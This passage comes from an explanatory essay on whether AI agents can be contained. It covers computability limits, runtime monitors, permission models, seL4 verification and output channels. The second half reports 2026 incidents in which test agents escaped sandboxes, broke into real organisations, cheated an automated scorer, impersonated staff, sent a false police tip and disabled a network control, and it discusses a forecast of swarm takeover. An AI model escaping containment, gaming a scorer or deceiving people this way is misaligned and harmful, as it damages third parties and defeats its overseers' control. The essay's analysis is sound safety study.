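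The core of the argument goes back to a 1953 theorem by Henry Gordon Rice, according to *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021) from CSER, a Cambridge centre that studies existential risks. Rice showed that no general procedure can determine whether a program's behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have it or none do. *Logical Limitations to Machine Ethics with Consequences to Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2014) had already applied the halting problem to the ethics of machines.

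### What the proof rules out

The proof shows that no single procedure classifies every program correctly, but it does not show that any particular program is impossible to classify or confine. CSER cites a program that prints "I am not dangerous" and stops, which is entirely predictable. Similarly, no procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement, but Pythagoras' theorem still has a proof.

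The proof also assumes unlimited memory. A real computer has a finite number of states, so a program running on it must eventually halt or return to an earlier state and repeat forever. An observer could in principle wait to see which happens, but this is rarely practical. A machine with 64 bits of memory has 2⁶⁴ states, and at a billion steps per second it could take 585 years to go through them. With one kilobyte, the number of states is about 10²⁴⁶⁶.

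A more useful way around the theorem is to accept some false alarms. Alfonseca and colleagues call a system containable only if a controller blocks it when it would do harm and allows it otherwise. Suppose a controller instead runs a program only if it can prove within an hour that the program is harmless. If the proofs and the definition of harm are sound, it never runs a harmful program, though it may block some harmless ones.

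Alfonseca and colleagues write that people deciding whether a machine is harmful would, at best, face a small but positive error rate. That is right, but the errors need not include approving a harmful machine. Iyad Rahwan, one of the researchers, says in the Max Planck Society's *We wouldn’t be able to control superintelligent machines* that the problem "makes the containment algorithm unusable". This is true of an algorithm that must wait for a definite answer, but one with a time limit can refuse to approve the machine when time runs out.

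Such a controller might refuse nearly everything useful, though. Formal verification means proving mathematically that a program behaves as specified. Alfonseca and colleagues point out that it works only for restricted programs, such as those that schedule trains, while a superintelligent system would take in data about the whole world. CSER replies that engineers could build an AI that doesn't run arbitrary programs, since the problems people care about aren't arbitrary.

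This reply doesn't fit a coding agent well, because its job is to write and run programs that nobody has seen before. A self-learning agent may also change its own code after the check. CSER accepts that AI systems may be hard to predict in practice, even if no theorem shows that they must be. Proving in advance that a capable agent will behave well is therefore an unpromising way to contain it, but there are other ways.

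### Enforcing a limit without predicting behaviour

Suppose HaltHarm is running on one of the company's computers, and its harmful action is to send the customer list to a competitor over the network. Nobody has a general method for deciding whether *T* will finish, but the company can disconnect the computer.

| | *T* halts | *T* never halts |
|---|---|---|
| Computer with a network connection | The list goes out | Nothing goes out |
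| Computer without a network connection | The attempt fails | Nothing goes out |

Without a connection, the list stays in the building whatever *T* is. The computer starts without a connection and nothing the program can do creates one, so no state the program can reach includes a connection, just as the seven-machine agent could not reach a machine without the right link. These two facts are enough even if the agent has rewritten itself a thousand times.

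The guarantee holds only if both facts are true of the real computer, so a forgotten wireless card would break it. It also covers only the network, so the program could still delete the list, or somebody could carry it out on a memory stick.

A company that needs the connection can use a monitor that checks each step before the program takes it and stops the program if that step would break a rule. Fred Schneider, in *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), worked out which rules such a monitor can enforce. The monitor can use the program's past steps and the one it is about to take, but it cannot predict later steps or compare alternative runs.

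A monitor can enforce a rule only if every violation happens at a definite step and nothing afterwards can undo it. In symbols, let *G* be the set of runs that obey the rule. For every run σ that is not in *G*, there must be a number of steps *i* such that

σ[..*i*]τ ∉ *G* for every τ,

where σ[..*i*] is the first *i* steps of σ and τ is any way the run might continue. Computer scientists call such a rule a safety property, although it need not have anything to do with safety in the everyday sense.

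One of Schneider's examples is a rule that a program may not send messages after it has read a file. The monitor has two states, "no file read" and "file read". It starts in the first and switches to the second when the program reads a file. From then on, the monitor stops the program if the program tries to send anything. The monitor can do this without any information about the program's purpose or the reason for the message.

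| Rule for the billing agent | Can a monitor enforce it? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Never open the payroll file | Yes | The monitor can block the attempt |
| Send nothing after reading a customer file | Yes | The monitor only has to remember whether a read has happened |
| Reveal nothing about the customer file | Not exactly | One run does not show what the agent would have sent if the file had been different |
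| Eventually answer every customer | No | However long a customer has waited, an answer may still come |

Suppose the agent reads a file and then sends the message "Invoice 40 is ready". The message is harmless if the agent would have sent it whatever the file contained, but it is a leak if the agent chose the number 40 to signal something in the file. A monitor that sees only one run can't tell which happened. It can still prevent the leak by blocking everything the agent sends after a read, but this also blocks harmless messages.

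HaltHarm is no harder to monitor than any other program. The monitor lets *T* run, however long it takes, and intervenes only if the program reaches the harmful action. But someone has to describe that action as steps the monitor can recognise, which is hard for a vague rule such as one against unfairness.

Schneider also lists practical conditions. The monitor must be able to stop the program, and the program must be unable to alter the monitor or its inputs. The rule must cover every relevant kind of step. A system may offer many ways to send a message, some of them obscure, and a rule against sending messages fails if its designers miss one.

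### Whether a permission can spread

Disconnecting the computer works because the program can't create a connection. It is harder to be sure that a program can't gain a permission, because many systems let users pass permissions to one another. In *Protection in Operating Systems* (1976), Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman studied whether anyone can predict where a permission will end up.

"Protection in Operating Systems" describes a system by a table, called an access matrix, and a list of commands that change it. In one example, Sam creates two files, Code and Data, and lets Joe run Code and read Data.

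| | Code | Data |
|---|---|---|
| Sam | Own | Own |
| Joe | Execute | Read |

Under the commands in this example, only a file's owner can give others rights to it, so Joe cannot pass on his right to read Data, though another set of commands might let him. Harrison and colleagues ask whether any sequence of commands could add a given right to a cell of the table that did not already contain it. They recommend leaving trusted users such as Sam out of this question, since an owner can obviously give rights to others.

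No procedure can determine for every system whether a right will leak. The proof uses a table of permissions to imitate a Turing machine, a simple theoretical computer that reads and writes symbols on an endless tape. Each user in the table stands for one square of the tape and owns the user that stands for the next square. The rights users have to themselves record the symbols, and an extra right marks the square the machine is reading. Each command imitates one step of the machine by deleting some rights and adding others, and creates a new user when the machine needs more tape. One particular right appears only if the machine reaches its final state. A general method for predicting leaks would therefore solve a version of the halting problem, which no procedure can do.

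More restricted systems are easier to analyse.

| System | Can a procedure decide whether a right could leak? |
|---|---|
| Any commands of this kind | No |
| Nobody can create new users or files | Yes, but probably too slowly for large systems |
| Each command makes only one change | Yes, but few real systems work this way |
| Take-grant model | Yes, in time proportional to the size of the system |

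In *The Foundational work of Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Revisited*, Tripunitara and Li later found two errors in the 1976 paper. One was in the proof of how hard the problem is when each command makes only one change. That error does not affect the proof that the general problem is undecidable.

According to *Chapter 3. Foundational Results*, from a computer security textbook, Jones, Lipton and Snyder presented a system with a fast procedure in the same year. In their take-grant model, a program with a "take" right over another can copy that program's rights, and a program with a "grant" right over another can give it its own rights.

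Suppose a reporting program can read the customer database, and the billing agent has a take right over the reporting program and a grant right over an email agent. The billing agent can copy the right to read the database and give it to the email agent. If all the programs cooperate, rights can spread along any chain of take and grant links. The direction of a link doesn't matter, because two cooperating programs can create a third and pass rights through it. To find out whether the email agent could ever read the database, the company only has to look for a chain between the email agent and a program that can already read it. With 1,000 programs and 5,000 links, a computer can do this almost instantly.

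The calculation covers only permissions that spread through the rules, so it would not reveal a fault in the software that enforces the rules. To rule out such faults, somebody would have to prove that the software works correctly.

### The seL4 kernel

The strongest example of such a proof concerns seL4, a small operating-system kernel. According to seL4's developers, the proof connects the kernel's security properties to a precise specification of what it should do, then to the C code that programmers wrote, and finally to the binary code that the processor runs. A computer has checked each part of the proof.

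- Functional correctness: the C code does what the specification describes and nothing else.
- Binary correctness: the binary code does what the C code describes.
- Integrity: a program cannot change data without authorisation.
- Availability: a program cannot interfere with another program's use of resources.
- Confidentiality: a program cannot learn another program's information without authorisation.

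The kernel's security properties hold whatever code runs on top of it, so nobody has to prove anything about the agent. The proof still applies if the agent learns new skills or rewrites itself. Turing's result does not rule out such a proof, because the proof concerns one particular kernel rather than every possible program.

The developers report finding no functional-correctness defects in the verified code since they completed that proof in 2009. They did find defects in parts the proof does not cover, including startup code and multicore versions. This pattern is consistent with the proof having prevented defects, although it covers only about 10,000 lines of code.

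Not every version of the kernel has all five properties, and the guarantees depend on assumptions about everything outside the proof. seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* lists the main ones:

- about 340 lines of low-level assembly code on Arm processors, and a similar amount on others, are correct;
- about 1,200 lines of startup code leave the kernel in the right initial state;
- the hardware works as described, and nobody has tampered with it;
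- devices that can access memory directly do not overwrite the kernel.

The assumption about devices matters for AI because accelerators usually access memory directly, so the software that controls them would need its own proof. The company could avoid needing that proof by running the model on a separate computer and using seL4 only on the machine where the agent's commands run. The guarantee would also fail if a cosmic ray changed a bit of memory, or if the company gave the agent permission to write to files it should not touch.

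The confidentiality proof doesn't cover timing channels, which are covert channels that pass information through how fast shared hardware responds. According to *Two interfaces for seL4 kernel verification* (Sison, 2026), the kernel can prevent these leaks only if the hardware lets it either divide the shared parts between programs or clear them before each switch. Clearing must take a constant time. If it takes between 10 and 50 microseconds depending on what the first program did, the delay can carry information to the next program, so the kernel should always wait the full 50.

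When tested, common x86 and Arm processors lacked some of the features needed to block timing channels. Sison's group and researchers at ETH Zürich now have an experimental processor that provides them, but the proof that seL4 blocks these channels on such hardware is unfinished. Trustworthy Systems' *The seL4 verification project* also lists proofs for several processor cores as work in progress.

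Another gap lies between the kernel and the programs that use it. Sison says nobody has yet proved that the formal specification matches everything in the reference manual about requests to the kernel, so a programmer who relies on the manual could build a faulty system on a kernel that meets its specification. His group has nearly finished the proofs for some important cases.

The guarantee is still useful within these limits. If an agent has no physical access to the machine, a correctly configured seL4 system leaves it far fewer possible faults to exploit than an ordinary system does. The integrity guarantee also holds against every program that runs on the kernel, however intelligent, so an agent cannot change every rule made of software.

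### The person who reads the output

Even a perfect kernel would let through whatever the agent is allowed to tell people. The philosopher David Chalmers discussed this problem in terms of a "leakproof singularity", an ideal in which people create advanced AI inside a simulated world that nothing can leave. He concluded that this is impossible or at least pointless, because observing the AI lets information out, and an AI that has no effect on people is useless to them.

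Chalmers was most worried about AI far beyond human ability. Such a system could persuade the people watching it to let it out by promising to cure diseases or end poverty. Even if it never spoke to them, it could use what it knew about human psychology to behave in ways that would make them release it. He therefore wanted to stop information from getting in as well as out. Today's language models do not meet this condition because they learn from human writing. Chalmers still thought simulated worlds were worthwhile for early systems because they would give people time to study an AI before it could affect anything outside.

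Yampolskiy (2011), in *Leakproofing the singularity*, treats the same problem as one of computer security and proposes a protocol for safer confinement. He claims only that it might delay harm. According to Alfonseca and colleagues, he suggests limiting the AI to yes-or-no answers and believes that people should never release it. Chalmers was not sure he agreed. He argued that somebody will probably build an unconfined AI eventually, so it would be better if the first one were benign. Yampolskiy (2022) goes further than his earlier paper and argues that people cannot fully control advanced AI.

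Babcock, Kramar and Yampolskiy (2017) list three threats that a container must withstand: information leaks, cyberattacks from inside and manipulation of people. The persuasion experiments described earlier suggest that manipulation is a realistic threat, although they tested opinions and small donations rather than escape attempts.

One response is to restrict what the system can say, as with an oracle that only answers questions. *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI* acknowledges that an oracle could manipulate people or make them dependent on it. But it calls such an AI "strictly safer" than one that can act freely, and recommends further precautions.

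Because even a yes-or-no answer can mislead, it also helps if people can check answers without trusting the AI. Suppose a simple program rejects every answer that fails a fixed test, and *N* possible answers would pass. By choosing among them, the AI can send at most

log₂ *N*

bits of its own. This leaves out what it could signal by answering late or not at all.

| Request | Answers that pass | Bits the AI can choose |
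|---|---|---|
| List a number's prime factors in ascending order | 1 | 0 |
| Answer yes or no, with no way to check | 2 | 1 |
| Find a delivery route shorter than the current one | 1 million, for example | 20 |
| Write a 3,000-character report, with no way to check | 2²⁴⁰⁰⁰, at eight bits per character | 24,000 |

The prime factors are safer than the yes-or-no answer, although they may be much longer. Anyone can check that the factors are prime and that their product is the original number, and only one list is correct.

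Most commercial work doesn't have a single correct answer. Many edits to the billing program would pass the company's tests, and some might cause harm in cases the tests don't cover. The company could instead ask the agent only for the correct amount on each disputed bill and have a simple program check it against the contract. That would leave the agent almost no room to mislead anyone, but the company's own programmers would still have to repair the billing program.

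## What the containment failures of 2026 show

In 2026, AI agents under test repeatedly affected computers and people that their operators had meant to keep out of reach. Most of the tests measured hacking ability, so the operators had told the agents to attack something, and in some cases had also reduced the models' usual safeguards. These episodes test the Containment premise in a way that a simulated network cannot, because the agents affected real organisations.

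Four cases have a detailed public record. OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face. Claude models broke into three organisations during tests for Anthropic. Agents targeted strangers on the internet while AISI was testing them. In October, agents run by Trajectory Labs, an AI safety company, tried to break into the website of Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress. The table splits the October case in two because Trajectory Labs put up barriers partway through.

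| Case | Intended scope | What the agents reached | Duration | What ended it | Barrier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents and Hugging Face | Separate sandboxes without internet access | Dozens of servers and some private data | July 9–13 | Hugging Face cut off their access | Defeated |
| Claude models and three organisations | A fictional target on a simulated network | The organisations' real systems | Six runs between April and July | Probably the end of each run | None, by mistake |
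| AISI's tests | A simulated network | Real people and organisations, but every attempt failed | July 25–28 | AISI found the activity and contained it | None |
| Trajectory Labs, first attempt | The open web, with the model's built-in safeguards | Epoch AI's live website and staff | About three hours on October 20 | A move to a copy of the site | None |
| Trajectory Labs, second attempt | A local copy of the site | The live website again | From October 23 | Trajectory Labs suspended all tests on November 2 | Defeated several times |

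### A barrier that failed

In July, OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of how well models can exploit software faults. According to OpenAI, the main cause of the incident was an internal research model about the size of GPT-5.6 Sol, running with reduced safeguards. TechCentral.ie's *Hundreds of agents went rogue in lead up to Hugging Face breach* reports that OpenAI had enabled neither internet access nor contact between agents. The agents got out by exploiting faults in software that their sandboxes shared.

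Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), investigators from METR, which measures what AI systems can do, and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, later spent six days at OpenAI. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, they found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. Greenblatt adds in a summary of the findings that the agents took only four hours to develop a way of cheating on any ExploitGym task, then spent days trying to trick the automatic scorer into accepting it.

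The blogger Dubach, drawing on Hugging Face's own report, dates the first recovered action to 02:28 UTC on July 9. The agents entered the production systems that serve the company's users on July 11. Hugging Face cut them off on July 13, after 17,613 recorded actions. By then they had run their own code on dozens of servers and gained full control of one, according to IBTimes UK's *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears*. They had also obtained a limited amount of private data and credentials for the company's internal messaging. OpenAI says the attack did not affect customer data or services.

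The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that Hugging Face contained the attack without knowing who was responsible. OpenAI noticed unusual activity only on July 19, six days after the attack ended. According to OpenAI's technical report, agents had already used the shared software to contact one another in May and had compromised it in early July, causing an outage. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed and failed to act on several such signs.

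This is the best evidence for the Containment premise, because OpenAI had set an enforced limit and the agents got past it without anyone telling them to. But the limit was weaker than it could have been. All the sandboxes depended on the same software, and a shared fault like this makes extra layers nearly useless. An air gap would have left no route to the internet. The July breach is therefore stronger evidence against ordinary sandboxes than against containment in general.

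### Tests with an open connection

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three incidents in which a Claude model reached the internet from an outside partner's test environment, or while interacting with one, and then got into an organisation's real systems. Anthropic looked for such cases after OpenAI's disclosure. According to the law firm Lowenstein, it reviewed 141,006 test runs and found six affected ones, or about one in 23,500.

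Internet access was on by mistake, so the agents did not have to break out. *Anthropic Reveals Claude Breached Three Companies* (Valverde, 2026) reports that Anthropic blames a misunderstanding with the partner. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* describes one such mix-up, in which its engineers invented a company name for the target of a test and did not notice that a real website already used it. The models stayed inside the simulation in most runs, but in a handful they targeted the real site.

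Nobody seems to have interrupted the Claude intrusions, which presumably ended when the tests did. State of AI's *Anthropic Says Claude Models Breached Three Organizations During Cybersecurity Tests* (2026) reports that the earliest of the three cases Anthropic first identified was in April, and that two of the three organisations had not noticed anything. Anthropic's review also missed a fourth case, from January, in which Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its target unreachable, looked for another way to complete the task and gained access to real systems. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic admit rogue AI agents did more than first thought* reports that Anthropic had relied on an AI agent to search the transcripts and did not find this case until August.

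AISI's agents also had internet access. In 10 of AISI's 122 runs of a hacking challenge, an agent acted against real people or organisations. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and 2 by GPT-5.6 Sol. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project. It invented identities to pressure the project's maintainer, according to the Associated Press' *A Timeline of Developments in AI Safety* (2026). The maintainer rejected the code.

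AISI contained the incident about an hour after discovering it. In a technical paper quoted by Willison, AISI says it knows of no real-world harm and is unsure how far the model recognised that its targets were real. Chaos Labs' blog post *When Cyber Agents Go Off-Script* argues that giving agents internet access while relying on prompts to contain them creates the conditions for this kind of misconduct, and on its account a stated rule was the only limit on AISI's agents.

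These cases show that competent organisations sometimes fail to put up a barrier, and that agents may then go far outside their task. They are not evidence that agents can defeat barriers, since there were none to defeat. The Containment premise can also be true for this reason, because nobody can rely on a barrier that staff forget to switch on. But this problem is much easier to fix. An engineer can check before a test that a machine has no connection, whereas it is very hard to check that the software guarding a connection has no unknown faults.

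### Barriers added during a test

Trajectory Labs tested whether agents would misbehave when they could not succeed. It told agents based on Google's Gemini 4 Argon to find the official answers to nonexistent problems, supposedly from Epoch AI's mathematics test FrontierMath, and never to give up. According to TecnoAndroid's *Gemini*, about 40 agents began probing Epoch AI's live website on October 20, looking for administrators' passwords and test records. Epoch AI noticed and opened a hotline for the agents to write to its staff. Within three hours, the agents had sent 487 messages, sometimes posing as employees, and 36,411 requests to a decoy address.

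Trajectory Labs discovered the activity by reading the agents' transcripts and told Epoch AI the next morning. The two organisations agreed to continue on a local copy of the site. On October 23, some agents worked out that they were using a copy and found their way back to the original. Trajectory Labs blocked them, but they got through again by other routes. From October 26, Epoch AI allowed further experiments knowing the agents would be online. Trajectory Labs suspended all the tests on November 2, according to GeekWeek's *Niewinny asystent?*.

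Epoch AI's *AI agents attempted exploits on our website* reports that the agents accessed no private data. Epoch AI relies on Trajectory Labs' identification of the model involved and has not verified it.

In a final round, Trajectory Labs put agents in environments with no network and a dummy control that appeared to block the connection. The agents switched the control off in all three complete runs but could not get online. They behaved as the earlier agents had, so the earlier agents could get online only because the operators had left a connection in place. Filters on a live connection have to cover every route, and Trajectory Labs was adding them one at a time, after agents had already found a way through.

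Trajectory Labs says it never asked the agents to break in or impersonate anyone. It admits it should have got Epoch AI's permission and used more safeguards, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google perd le contrôle de ses IA Gemini*. Trajectory Labs also says the industry has no common safety standard for such tests, IT之家's *谷歌 Gemini 4 Argon 安全测试失控* reports.

### What came to light later

Outsiders found several more cases before the companies announced them. In *Early rogue AI agent activity and attempts to hack found on urlquery.net*, Cable, Chiu and colleagues (2026) traced agent activity back to at least March 6 and linked some of it to OpenAI. Most of them work at or with Transluce, an AI research lab. A week later, in *AI Agents Targeted U.S. and Canadian Government Websites*, they described failed attempts to hack one government website in each country. They found no case in this data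 where agents had obtained non-public information.

On June 18, an OpenAI agent doing medical research obtained non-public files from a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The portal contains no individual medical records, and the government says the agent did not compromise the underlying Medicare systems, according to Mint's *OpenAI rogue agents targeted govt and varsity websites in US, Australia*. OpenAI informed the government on September 10.

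OpenAI agents also used at least ten outside websites as message boards, without hacking them. *What Also Happened*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes an update in which OpenAI said it had notified dozens of third parties about its agents' activities. Another agent escaped from an OpenAI sandbox on September 20. Ynet's *גוגל חושפת מודל AI חדש, אבל לא ממהרת לשחרר אותו לציבור* describes what may be the same episode, in which OpenAI's monitoring system detected the agent within minutes of it getting online, but the automatic stop failed and it kept going for more than two hours.

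The time it took operators to find out varied greatly.

| Case | When it began | When the operator knew | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, fourth Anthropic case | January | August | About seven months |
| OpenAI agent and the Medicare portal | June 18 | By September 10 | Up to 12 weeks |
| OpenAI agents and Hugging Face | July 9 | July 19 | 10 days |
| AISI's tests | July 25 | By July 28 | Up to 3 days |
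| Trajectory Labs, first attempt | October 20 | By the next morning | Less than a day |

The later delays are shorter, perhaps because operators started looking once the Hugging Face attack had happened. Knowing sooner is not enough if the mechanism for stopping an agent then fails. The table also leaves out any episode that nobody has found, so the fact that every known case ended does not show that no agent is still active.

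### What limited the agents

Missing permissions stopped some of the agents. The agents at Hugging Face could run code on dozens of servers but had full control of only one. In the United States, agents used a login they had found online to take data from the Census Bureau's website. The Commerce Department, quoted in The Indian Express' *US govt sites as targets, evading CAPTCHAs*, said they got only information that anyone could have downloaded.

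In the most serious case, Hugging Face detected the agents and cut them off two days after they entered its production systems. But two of the organisations that Claude models broke into did not notice the intrusion. How far an agent gets may therefore depend on whose network it enters, which its operator does not control.

People and ordinary filters stopped other attempts. The open-source maintainer refused Mythos 5's code, although the model had tried hard to win approval. In July, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder, but the tip was marked as spam and never reached an officer, according to the Associated Press. Both safeguards existed for reasons unrelated to AI, and neither required knowledge of it.

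The agents' own aims also limited the damage. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's analysis, told Fortune (2026) that the agent there "wasn't trying to break things" and behaved somewhat cautiously. About 500 of the 1,200 agents did not join the attack, and at least one declined because it judged the activity malicious. *Anthropic Finds Claude Breached Real Companies During Security Evaluations* (Paganini, 2026) reports that the three Claude models also differed from one another in how they responded to evidence that their targets were real.

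This limit is unreliable. In its review of the AISI case, Anthropic found it very hard to turn Mythos 5 away from its attack, even after telling the model that it was on the wrong path and dealing with real people. The aims that kept agents from doing pointless damage also led them to go outside their environments when they were stuck. Ben Bernstein of the security company Huntress says that about 200 impossible tasks set off the Hugging Face attack. Claude Opus 4.6 had made its own task impossible, and Trajectory Labs had designed its task to be impossible. An operator who sets an agent's scope by thinking about how it will complete its task may overlook what it will try when it can't.

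### Were these ordinary security failures?

Many critics think the companies were careless and the agents unremarkable. The consultancy Forrester treats the Hugging Face attack as a failure of the test environment and says developers must prove such environments can contain the abilities they deliberately bring out. Chaos Labs accepts that the incidents deserve scrutiny but thinks the attention has fed a "dystopian narrative". Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, calls fears of uncontrollable AI unrealistic.

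The record supports much of this view. Anthropic's partner left a connection open, AISI's agents had access to the live internet, and OpenAI overlooked two months of warnings. Security staff have dealt with open connections, exposed passwords and shared software for decades, and a human intruder could have used the same weaknesses. Better security practice would have prevented most of these episodes.

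But poor security explains how the agents got out more than why they attacked. They picked a new target, invented colleagues and argued with a stranger, which a conventional test program left online by mistake would not do. According to CyberScoop, OpenAI concluded that the Hugging Face breach was as much a failure of alignment as of security. METR has documented 44 incidents involving agents from more than one leading developer, including escapes from tests, fabricated results and actions that users did not want, as The Decoder reports in *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. One of the investigators who examined the Hugging Face attack, writing in a personal capacity on the blog Planned Obsolescence, calls it a major warning shot, and perhaps the last.

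The security view supports the argument for unbounded reach less than it may seem to. If these were ordinary failures, ordinary measures can prevent many of them, and the Containment premise holds only where people neglect those measures. However, OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI neglected some of these measures, even though they are among the organisations with the most reason to take care.

### Amodei's forecast

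In a September 12 essay, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the AI industry to slow down (Franzen, 2026, *Anthropic CEO says AI swarm could ‘take over the entire Internet’*). Amodei thinks the Hugging Face attack could have been catastrophic if the agents had been more capable and just as misaligned. According to Tom's Guide's *Anthropic CEO just issued his biggest AI warning yet*, he worries that within 6 to 12 months such agents may be able to seize the whole internet with a lasting botnet (a large number of computers that an intruder controls without their owners' consent), and he puts the potential damage at hundreds of billions of dollars.

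The forecast depends mainly on Capability and Containment. The swarm would have to break into many different kinds of machine faster than their owners could repair them, and its developer would have to fail to contain it. The forecast does not require Learning, because greater skill could come from ordinary training. It does not require Rules either, because the swarm could exploit software faults without rewriting any rule it operates under. None of the five premises covers the agents' aims, but Amodei also assumes that developers will not have made the agents much better behaved by then.

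Physical hardware limits a botnet less than it limits self-copying. A machine in a botnet only has to run a small program that waits for commands, not the model itself, so a shortage of suitable accelerators would not protect it. The agents that send the commands still have to run somewhere. If they run on their developer's computers, as they would in a test like OpenAI's, the developer can switch them off once it knows what they are doing. A persistent botnet would therefore need agents that had moved elsewhere, unless the small programs could operate without them.

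The incidents support part of the forecast. They show that hundreds of agents can cooperate on an attack nobody ordered, defeat a barrier their developer relied on, and escape that developer's notice for days. The models' skill is also rising quickly. GPT-6 Astra broke into the simulated Zero Energy network, which GPT-5.6 Sol could not do.

The internet's size alone is a weak reason to think that agents on dozens of servers could not spread across it. If the number of compromised machines started at 50 and doubled every hour, it would reach about 52 million after 20 hours. The growth would stop when the agents ran out of machines they could break into, and the internet's many systems have different faults and different owners. The July agents got into the production systems of one company, which removed them in two days. Nothing that happened in 2026 shows that agents can keep control of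 machines while the owners are trying to retake them.

The incidents also give little reason to think that a swarm would try to take over the whole internet. The July agents were trying to fool a scorer and needed only a few particular systems to do it. A more capable swarm might have a goal for which millions of computers were useful, or might seize them on behalf of a human attacker. Amodei writes only that a swarm "could be capable" of the takeover, so the absence of one by September 2027 would not prove him wrong.

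In November, outages at Microsoft, the US Federal Aviation Administration, United Airlines and JPMorgan Chase made some people wonder whether such a takeover had begun. Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin said an unnamed technology contact suspected superintelligence, though Mullin himself was 98% certain the outages were not cyberattacks. According to IBTimes UK, a router installation caused the aviation agency's problem, a software bug caused JPMorgan Chase's, and insufficient network capacity caused Microsoft's.
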